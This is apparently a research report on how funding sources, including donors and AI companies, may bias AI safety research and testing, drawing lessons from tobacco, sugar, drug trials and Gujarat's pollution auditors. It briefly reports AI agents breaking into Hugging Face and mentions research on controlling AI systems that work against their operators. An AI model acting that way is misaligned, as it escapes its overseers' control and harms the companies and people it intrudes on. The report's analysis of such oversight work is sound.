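The donors did favour catastrophic risks, as they say themselves, and harms such as discrimination have clearly been a minor concern. Tallinn's fund offers a rough measure of this preference, because its Fairness evaluators in 2025 included academics with broader interests in AI ethics. For example, they recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, for which the other panels recommended nothing. The Fairness evaluators' recommendations came to 5% of the fund's money in 2025 and 13% in 2026.

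The word "speculative" fits these donors' concerns less well than it did in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to help analyse the break-in. Redwood had spent years studying how to control AI systems that work against their operators, mostly with Coefficient's money. This is good evidence that one part of the portfolio addressed a real danger, but it doesn't show that the donors were right to spend so little on harms that people were already suffering.

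The claim that the donors took money away from work on AI's present harms has much less support. Without AI safety, Moskovitz and Tuna would most likely have given more to fighting malaria or to farm animal welfare. Granted AI (2026) reports that ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a $500 million coalition for AI work in the public interest, although its first grants totaled only $18 million. The donors seem to have expanded research on AI's risks more than they diverted it, while making catastrophic risk a far larger part of it.

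Even if money isn't limited, public attention might be, and warnings about catastrophe could then distract from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) by showing 10,800 people different news headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophes. However, the experiments tested the effect of reading a few headlines, not of years of grants, and did not cover researchers choosing a career.

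There is better evidence for a close community. In 2025 Tallinn's evaluators included two leaders of MIRI, one of the largest recipients. The fund also gave $1.3 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped to develop the S-process and now runs its own version, Lightcone Commons. Tallinn and Moskovitz are the main known funders of that platform too, so it is less of an alternative source of money than it appears, and its evaluators include Soares and Mowshowitz. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife works at MATS, one of Coefficient's grantees. None of this is evidence of dishonesty, and a small field will always have conflicts of interest, but applicants whose ideas these people find unconvincing have few other sources of funding.

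The community does take in newcomers, though. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, mostly small ones to people starting out in the field. Schmidt's programme brings in university scientists, and Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in mathematics for work unrelated to AI. Research on AI safety also extends well beyond what these donors fund. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical problems with current systems. Both later served as evaluators on Tallinn's Fairness Track.

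Gebru and Torres are right that some safety donors helped build the technology. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round. But Gebru and Torres describe a single movement, and the people they include in it now disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI. MIRI wants to stop development, Tallinn wants laws to slow it down, and Schmidt Sciences spends much of its AI money on speeding it up. Examining grants cannot settle the argument about eugenics, which is a question for historians of ideas.

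The grants to Horizon show that a donor paid for access to government. Their effect on policy is unknown because nobody has compared what lawmakers did with and without a fellow, as Ash and colleagues did for judges before and after their economics course. Rejected applications would help test whether the community is closed by showing whether evaluators turned down equally good proposals from outsiders, but most of these donors publish only the proposals they accepted.

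## When the payer has a stake in the result: tobacco, sugar and medicines

A donor who believes AI is dangerous may dislike a study that contradicts that belief, but a company can lose sales because of a study of its product. Researchers have examined such financial conflicts of interest most closely in tobacco, food and medicine. Lawsuits against cigarette makers made millions of internal documents public, and drug companies have funded thousands of trials that can be compared with trials funded by others.

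### Four routes to a funding effect

A funding effect is a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concluded. If 80% of company-funded trials favour a drug and only 60% of other trials do, there is a funding effect whatever its cause, even if nobody faked any data.

Suppose a company sells a painkiller and suspects it harms the heart. The company could choose harmless questions, such as how genes and stress cause heart disease, and fund good research on them. It could choose a favourable design, such as a six-week trial in healthy young adults, who rarely have heart attacks. It could hold back results by running four trials and publishing only the two that went well. Or it could publish all four but promote the best two by paying for conferences and review articles that discuss them at length.

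Comparing studies' conclusions will usually miss the effect of funding harmless questions. The research on genes may be accurate, and nobody would classify it as favourable to the painkiller. A company can therefore have a large influence on a subject even where the measured funding effect is small.

### Tobacco

In 1954 the largest American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Scientists had recently produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, and the companies announced they would fund independent research on whether smoking caused lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the companies' heads that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

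Much of the science was sound. The Council had a board of respected scientific advisers, and many of its grants went to university researchers who studied genetics, viruses or the basic biology of cancer. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings et al., 1991) surveyed the Council's grantees and found that more than 90% agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The money had not changed their minds, but as long as they worked on other possible causes of cancer, the companies could point to their research as a sign that the link to smoking was still in question.

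Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the Council's funding decisions directly, and that the Council gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. In a 1978 memo, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson explained that such projects helped find scientists who might testify for the industry.

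Three of the tobacco companies founded a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988, when the main dispute had moved to passive smoking (breathing in other people's smoke). From 1989 to 1993, the companies split its work between projects that scientists had reviewed, which received $11.2 million, and projects that tobacco executives had approved, which received $4.0 million. About 70% of the scientist-reviewed projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the executive-approved projects concerned tobacco smoke, but most of them measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than whether it made them ill. For one study, the industry's trade association chose where the researchers took their measurements.

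The companies also held back results. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, and company executives in the United States decided which findings to publish. Philip Morris didn't publish the laboratory's finding that the smoke from a cigarette's burning tip, which bystanders breathe, was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. A tobacco consultant published a Japanese study suggesting that research on smokers' wives was unreliable because some women who called themselves non-smokers in fact smoked. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later reported that the published analysis left some of it out and that the full data changed the conclusion.

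The tobacco industry promoted results it liked by paying for scientific meetings and publishing the talks, often as special issues of medical journals. Bero and her colleagues compared articles from meetings on passive smoking with a random sample of ordinary journal articles. The meeting articles were more than twice as likely to support the industry's position that tobacco was not harmful (46% against 20%) and much less likely to disclose who had paid for them (22% against 60%). Industry representatives cited the meeting articles to regulators as if they were normal research papers.

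Review articles, which summarise existing evidence, offer a cleaner test because every author has the same studies to read. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was not harmful. Those 29 made up 94% of the reviews by affiliated authors, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews, or 13%, found no harm.

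Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as unaffiliated authors to find passive smoking harmless (94% against 13%). Barnes and Bero report the difference as an odds ratio of 88, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. This does not mean "88 times as likely", because odds ratios become very large when one group is almost unanimous.

The effect is very large, but its cause is less certain. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated if he had taken part in any activity the industry sponsored, so a scientist who already doubted the danger and accepted an invitation to a tobacco conference would count. Some authors may have changed their views after taking the money, and the industry may have funded others because of views they already held. Barnes and Bero also found no link between a review's quality and its conclusion, but the confidence interval for quality was so wide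 that they could easily have missed one.

Legal settlements in the late 1990s closed both research bodies. In 2000 Philip Morris started a new grant programme with a similar structure, and three of its six scientific advisers had earlier ties to the Center. A federal court later banned American tobacco companies from recreating the closed bodies. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, began funding a new research organisation, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* treats the foundation's work as a modern version of the same strategy.

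### Sugar

The tobacco committee hired one of its first senior scientists, Robert Hockett, from the sugar industry. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that he had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. The paper is mainly about the industry's influence on tooth decay research. When the American government planned a programme against tooth decay around 1970, sugar producers could not plausibly deny that sugar played a part. Instead they promoted research on a vaccine and on enzymes that would break up dental plaque. The government's first call for proposals incorporated 78% of a report the industry had submitted. The vaccine and enzymes were reasonable things to study, because a vaccine would have been valuable, but neither required anyone to eat less sugar.

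The better-known case concerns heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) uses letters in university archives to trace the history of a review that three Harvard nutrition scientists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. The Sugar Research Foundation paid $6,500 for the review, about $49,000 in 2016 money. It also set the review's objective, supplied articles for the scientists to discuss and saw drafts. The review blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the payment.

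The historians Johns and Oppenheimer objected in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), arguing that scientists in the 1960s routinely worked with industry and that the review reflected what its authors already thought. The Harvard group had just finished a study, partly funded by the dairy industry, which found that saturated fat mattered for heart disease and sugar had little effect. That result was bad for the dairy industry, so these scientists were evidently willing to disappoint a sponsor. The American Heart Association had also advised people to eat less saturated fat before the review appeared.

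Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Stanton Glantz replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the Harvard authors had judged studies implicating sugar more harshly than studies implicating fat. They also denied concluding that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy. The historians answered that members of Kearns's group had told journalists the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades".

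The historians are probably right that the review would have reached much the same conclusion without the payment. The practice was normal, which is a good defence of the scientists' characters but little evidence of what effect the money had. A sponsor that knows what experts think can pay the ones it agrees with to write at greater length and in a better journal. Promoting a view this way costs much less than changing anyone's mind. Myers similarly found that scientists rarely move far from their topics even for large grants.

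There is stronger evidence that the industry held back results. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses internal documents to reconstruct rat experiments that the foundation's successor paid for at the University of Birmingham. Early results suggested that sugar raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, through its effect on gut bacteria. The sponsor stopped funding the work and never published the data. The results might not have held up, but other scientists had no chance to check them.

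### Medicines

Most reports of drug trials name their funder, and many trials ask nearly the same question, so researchers can measure the funding effect much more precisely than for tobacco or sugar. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared trials by funder. It is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review draws on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

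| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Patients and staff satisfactorily blinded | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

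A ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies will favour a drug if 50 out of 100 other studies do. The evidence on harms is too limited to draw a conclusion.

Ordinary measures of study quality don't explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues compared how trials assigned patients at random, whether staff could predict the assignments, how many patients dropped out, and whether researchers reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored trials did no worse on any of these, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checks a sponsored trial's quality in the usual way could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

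These checks assess how fairly a trial answers its research question, but not whether that question was the right one. A trial can pass them all and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Bero, one of the Cochrane authors, lists other possible sources of bias in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), including the analysis of the data and "spin" in the conclusions. She calls the review "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review itself grades its evidence on results as moderate and on conclusions as low.

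Drug companies have held back results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) used the American drug regulator's files on 74 trials of antidepressants. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the remaining 36, journals had published 3 as disappointing and 11 in a way that made them look successful. The other 22 were unpublished. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), though the regulator considered only about half of the 74 positive. The published record can therefore be very misleading even when each paper looks respectable. These figures can't show whether companies are worse than university researchers, who also leave disappointing results unpublished.

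### Backing likely winners

Companies have an innocent explanation for the funding effect. A late-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a sensible company pays for one only if earlier evidence suggests that the drug works. A public funder may prefer to test treatments that doctors are unsure about. If companies tested drugs with a 64% chance of a favourable result and everyone else tested drugs with a 50% chance, the ratio of favourable results between the two groups would be about the same as Lundh and colleagues found, without any bias.

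Trials that compare competing drugs help test this, because two drugs can't both be better than each other. Heres and colleagues examined such trials of newer antipsychotics in a 2006 paper whose title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In 90% of the sponsored comparisons, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. The companies can't all have been backing the better drug, but each may have chosen doses and patients that suited its own product.

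Statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar pattern. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study in its sample found the sponsor's statin to be good value, including when compared with rival statins. These studies are weaker evidence than the antipsychotic trials, because drug prices differ between countries and years, so two rival drugs might each be the better buy somewhere.

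The mismatch between results and conclusions also counts against the innocent explanation. Backing good drugs could explain a company's good results, but not conclusions that go beyond them. However, the evidence for the mismatch comes from only six papers, and the top of the confidence interval is close to 1.

Selection, the innocent explanation, matters more for newer figures on influential research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials become highly cited partly because they succeed, so both percentages would be high even without bias from sponsors. Nobody has worked out how much of the overall funding effect in medicine is due to selection and how much to bias. Selection probably explains some of it, perhaps a lot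 in trials against a placebo, but it can't easily explain the comparisons between rival drugs on its own.

### Making researchers declare the outcome first

A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure by the usual statistical test. If researchers record ten unrelated measures and choose among them afterwards, the chance that at least one looks good rises to 22%. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by requiring researchers to enter their main outcome in a public register before they know the results. Anyone can later see whether they changed it or never reported it. A 1997 American law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading medical journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

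*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a branch of the NIH. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so researchers in nearly half of the later trials might have claimed success if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

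Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible, such as better routine care for heart patients. The outcomes tested also changed. Of the 17 early successes, 10 were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or narrowing of arteries, which are easier to improve than survival. But the drop remains among trials whose main outcome was death or serious illness. By a rough count, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

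The study is weaker evidence about company influence than people sometimes assume, because the government was the main funder throughout. Of the 25 later trials, 23 also had some industry money or free drugs, and their results were usually disappointing. The researchers who benefited from choosing their outcomes were mostly academics who wanted a success. Registration seems to restrain such researchers regardless of who funds the trial.

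The effect of requiring sponsors to report trial results also depends on enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* that sponsors had reported results for 41% of trials within the one-year legal deadline and 64% overall. Companies were more likely to comply than universities. A company can still register a trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor, or avoid studying a question whose answer could hurt it.

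### Sharing the bill with a regulator

American car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent much of the 1970s arguing about whether exhaust fumes harmed people. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute to do research that both would trust. The EPA and the industry each pay about half the cost. By 1986 the industry's share came from 24 manufacturers, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records that the agency gave $25 million for 2015–2020.

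The funders help set broad priorities, but independent scientists select the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes its comments with them. These rules prevent either funder from choosing the researchers or suppressing a result. In the India Environment Portal interview *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, a representative said that the institute also avoids recommending policies.

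The hardest test came in the 1990s, when the EPA proposed limits on fine particles in the air and relied heavily on two studies. A Harvard study had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data found a similar but smaller effect. Industry groups demanded the raw data, and Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality.

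Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute instead. The institute appointed a team under Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Canada who had taken no part in the original studies. The team checked the records against the original questionnaires, repeated the calculations and tried many other methods. In 2000 it reported almost the same results, including a 28% difference between the six cities where the original figure was 26%. It also found, among other complications, that pollution seemed to affect less educated people more, and that sulphur dioxide might account for part of the effect the second study had attributed to particles.

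Most scientists and the EPA accepted the original findings, and the EPA used them in later reviews of its limits. The political dispute continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data, and in 2018 the agency, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public. It adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court threw it out within weeks. A demand for open data can be sincere, but Bero's documents show that Philip Morris had quietly promoted a 1998 law that gave the public access to data from government-funded research but not from company-funded research.

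The institute has also published findings that helped the industry. In 2002 researchers it funded at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in their software had inflated their estimate of how daily pollution affects deaths. The corrected figure was between a third and a half lower. The institute published it and arranged for other groups to check their own results. An institute that served only the EPA would have had little reason to publicize the mistake.

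### What carries over to AI safety

AI companies pay for some of the outside research and testing of their own models, and they have the same kind of stake in the results as a drug company. They also control what outsiders can study, because nobody outside the company can examine an unreleased model or its training records without permission. This resembles Philip Morris's control over its German laboratory more than it resembles research on cigarettes themselves, which anyone could buy and test.

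The choice of design probably matters even more in AI testing than in medicine. Doctors agree that death is an important outcome, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon has to decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how hard to try to get around the model's refusals. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a test with one attempt will usually produce no successes, while one with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one. Both tests are honest, and a company that knew roughly how its model behaved could choose between them.

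Testers could adopt the equivalent of registration fairly easily by publishing the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern before they see the model. They would have to keep some details secret so that companies couldn't train their models on the test, but they could deposit those details with a third party. This would make it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards or to drop a test with unwelcome results without reporting it.

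Measuring a funding effect in AI safety would be much harder. The Cochrane review needed thousands of trials with comparable outcomes and named sponsors. In AI safety, groups with different funders have rarely repeated the same test on the same model, and companies replace their models within months. AI safety also has no equivalent of the regulator's files that let Turner and colleagues count the missing antidepressant trials.

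The direction of the bias is also less obvious in AI safety research. Cigarette makers always wanted research to show that smoking was safe. An AI company usually wants reassuring results, but a warning that its model is dangerously capable can also advertise the model's power or support rules that burden smaller competitors. Safety nonprofits have a stake too, because many of their donors give out of fear of AI, and a nonprofit that kept finding nothing to worry about might struggle to raise money. Bero accepts that one can expect public health groups to emphasise harm, and the American Cancer Society supported her own tobacco research. A fair study of funding bias in AI safety would have to compare donor-funded results with company-funded results without assuming that either set was neutral.

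The Health Effects Institute would be hard to copy for a different reason. Car makers paid for it because the EPA could impose expensive limits on their products, and they wanted those limits to rest on evidence they could trust. The EPA wanted limits that would survive a challenge. An AI company that faces no binding limit on its models has much less reason to help pay for a body that settles disputes about the evidence for a rule. Britain's Alignment Project also combines government and company money, but it funds new research and does not settle such disputes.

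## AI company money in outside research and testing

An AI company can support outside safety research by funding a researcher, contributing to a fund run by others, paying for a fellowship, providing computing power, or hiring a group to test its models. It can also let outsiders use a model before its release, which costs the company little and which no other funder can offer.

### Gifts, fellowships and pooled funds

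A company that gives money directly can choose both the topic and the researcher. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The programme included one-year fellowships of $150,000 each for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Anthropic has a fellowship in which outsiders spend several months on safety projects, usually with its own researchers as mentors. A company can use a fellowship to see how people work before offering them a job, so a programme that brings people into the field may also draw them away from independent research.

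A pooled fund can put an outside manager between AI companies and the researchers they fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, paid into its AI Safety Fund alongside Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over management and decided to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

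Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research partly with AI company money. UK AISI launched the project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and new backers who raised the total to £27 million. It offers up to £1 million per project, and the first grants averaged roughly £450,000. No full breakdown of who paid what is available, but OpenAI disclosed that it gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the fund.

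A company that supplies a fifth of a fund can't dictate its grants, but managers who hope the company will give again have some reason to avoid projects that might embarrass it. Nothing public suggests this has happened at the Alignment Project. The British institute also needs the companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models, so if it quarrels with one of them, it could lose access to those models as well as a contribution.

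### Why access can matter more than money

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has listed this among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies provide the computing even when METR isn't testing a particular model.

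Donors could replace the free computing, but not permission to study an unreleased model or to read the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. A research group that loses one donor can approach another, but if it loses OpenAI's permission, it cannot get that access to OpenAI's models from anyone else.

Testing groups that get access must also keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within its own staff. The system covers its relationships with AI companies as well as what it learns from them. Companies have good reason to want this, since a leak could help a competitor or a thief. But outsiders may therefore not know which companies a testing group is dealing with at a given time, or what it has agreed to keep secret.

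Outside testers increasingly want more access than AI companies have usually given. In September 2026, Apollo Research published several blog posts saying that outside testers should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, but a tester who works in a company's offices, on its computers and under its confidentiality rules would depend on that company even more.

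### What researchers have measured

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known comparison between large technology companies and cigarette makers in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argued that both fund academics partly to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer individual scientists' questions, and find sympathetic experts. They also looked up the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

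That figure shows how common the money was, but not how it affected research. A professor might have had one small grant from Google ten years earlier. The Abdallas' evidence about influence came mostly from similarities to the tobacco industry, and nobody has an archive of AI companies' internal documents like the one for cigarette makers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) covers about 50,000 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

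Companies may have funded the strongest research groups, which would have had many citations anyway. Companies also had more computing power, and for much of this period experiments with large models attracted the most attention. The difference in citations is therefore weak evidence that money buys influence. Even so, researchers who use citations to decide what to read will see more industry-funded work.

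The most relevant study on the choice of research topics is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from about 9,400 papers on generative AI, and compared five leading AI companies with six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found little research on several risky subjects, including medical and financial uses, addictive features and copyright.

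Findings on some of these neglected subjects could support a lawsuit against the company, which would give it a reason to study other things. A less suspicious explanation is that a company about to release a model needs to know whether it works. The study also covered the companies' own research, so it can't show what outsiders choose to study when they take company money. Outsiders who wanted to fill the gaps would need the companies' records of how people use the models.

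The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from social media research. In *Industry influence in high-profile social media research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the papers in top journals had authors with industry ties through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of those papers did not disclose the ties. A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing industry relationships accounted for much of the pattern, and undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' reviewers and editors. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of a platform's overall design.

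None of these studies tests for a funding effect in AI safety. The result may well carry over, since Meta and Google run social media platforms and also build advanced AI, but AI safety is a different field. Many safety researchers have worked at an AI company or hope to, and they often publish on websites with no disclosure rules.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024 as a test of AI systems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch kept the problems secret so that AI companies could not train their models on them. It had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors.

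On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's math benchmark. Earlier models had solved hardly any. That same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that nobody had publicly mentioned this support before the revision and that many contributors had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the comments that not disclosing it earlier had been a mistake.

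Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, where OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's rivals could not study them as OpenAI could.

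Neither party disclosed the price. One reader of the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

Epoch's two explanations of its silence differ slightly. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could always have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Both could be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a company without naming it, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch had told some mathematicians about "lab funding". Epoch didn't tell all of them, although it could have.

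Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. A contributor replied that even a written promise would only mildly reassure him, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. An OpenAI employee said the company had not trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development.

A company can gain from having a test without training on it. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a model on the same 300 problems, and each version has a 20% chance of solving any given problem. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. The best of the 20 would score about 24% on average, though it is no better than the others. If the versions did differ in ability, the company would learn which design worked best, and several commenters thought this was the main value of having the problems. They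 worried that mathematicians who had hoped to help the world notice dangerous progress had helped speed it up.

The published evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's 25% score was wrong. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a somewhat different set of problems, among other possible reasons for the gap. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024.

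Epoch had a reasonable case for taking OpenAI's money. It says it approached several potential funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, and without a sponsor the benchmark might have been smaller or might not have existed. Epoch also kept its freedom to publish test results. But it agreed not to name its sponsor. Naming OpenAI would have let mathematicians decide for themselves whether to take part and let readers judge OpenAI's announcement for themselves.

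Epoch promised to tell future contributors about any company sponsorship and company access to the data before they started, and to disclose both publicly. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned another, harder set of problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

### Auditors in Gujarat

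OpenAI paid Epoch for a test that it could use on any model. The conflict of interest is greater when a company pays someone to judge its own product, as companies routinely do with financial auditors and safety inspectors. The best experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. The factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors.

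Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a change to this system, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Shortly afterwards, other engineers repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports agreed with these checks.

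Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. Unusually many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Some auditors probably invented figures without measuring anything, since factories often paid less than a proper audit would have cost.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Many of the same firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully about the factories they had been assigned but continued to distort their reports about the ones that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

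Emissions from factories in the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. More accurate reports would have been of little use to people living nearby if factories had ignored them. Factories had reason to respond, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down if a report showed high pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the checks. Auditors had already become more truthful in the first year, before the bonus for accuracy began in the second.

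Auditors in Gujarat received their fee whatever they reported, but they wanted the factories to hire them again. Suppose an AI testing company makes a profit of $200,000 on each contract and expects five more contracts from the same client if the client is satisfied. A harsh report would then put $1 million of future profit at risk, even if the fee for the current contract is fixed. Banning fees that depend on the result would not remove this incentive to please the client.

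### The rules that AI evaluators set themselves

No regulator assigns testers to AI companies in this way, so testing groups write their own rules. Apollo Research published some of its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also advises AI companies, set out its own in *We are committed to transparency*. Redwood Research describes its work with companies more briefly in *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

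| | Money from AI companies | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, apart from free computing; no donations from employees of leading AI companies | Negotiates with each company | In its 2026 study of four companies, they could remove private information but not veto the report |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates, never dependent on the result; no separate grants or investments from companies it tests | Wants the same access as employees | Decides how open to be project by project; removes sensitive details |
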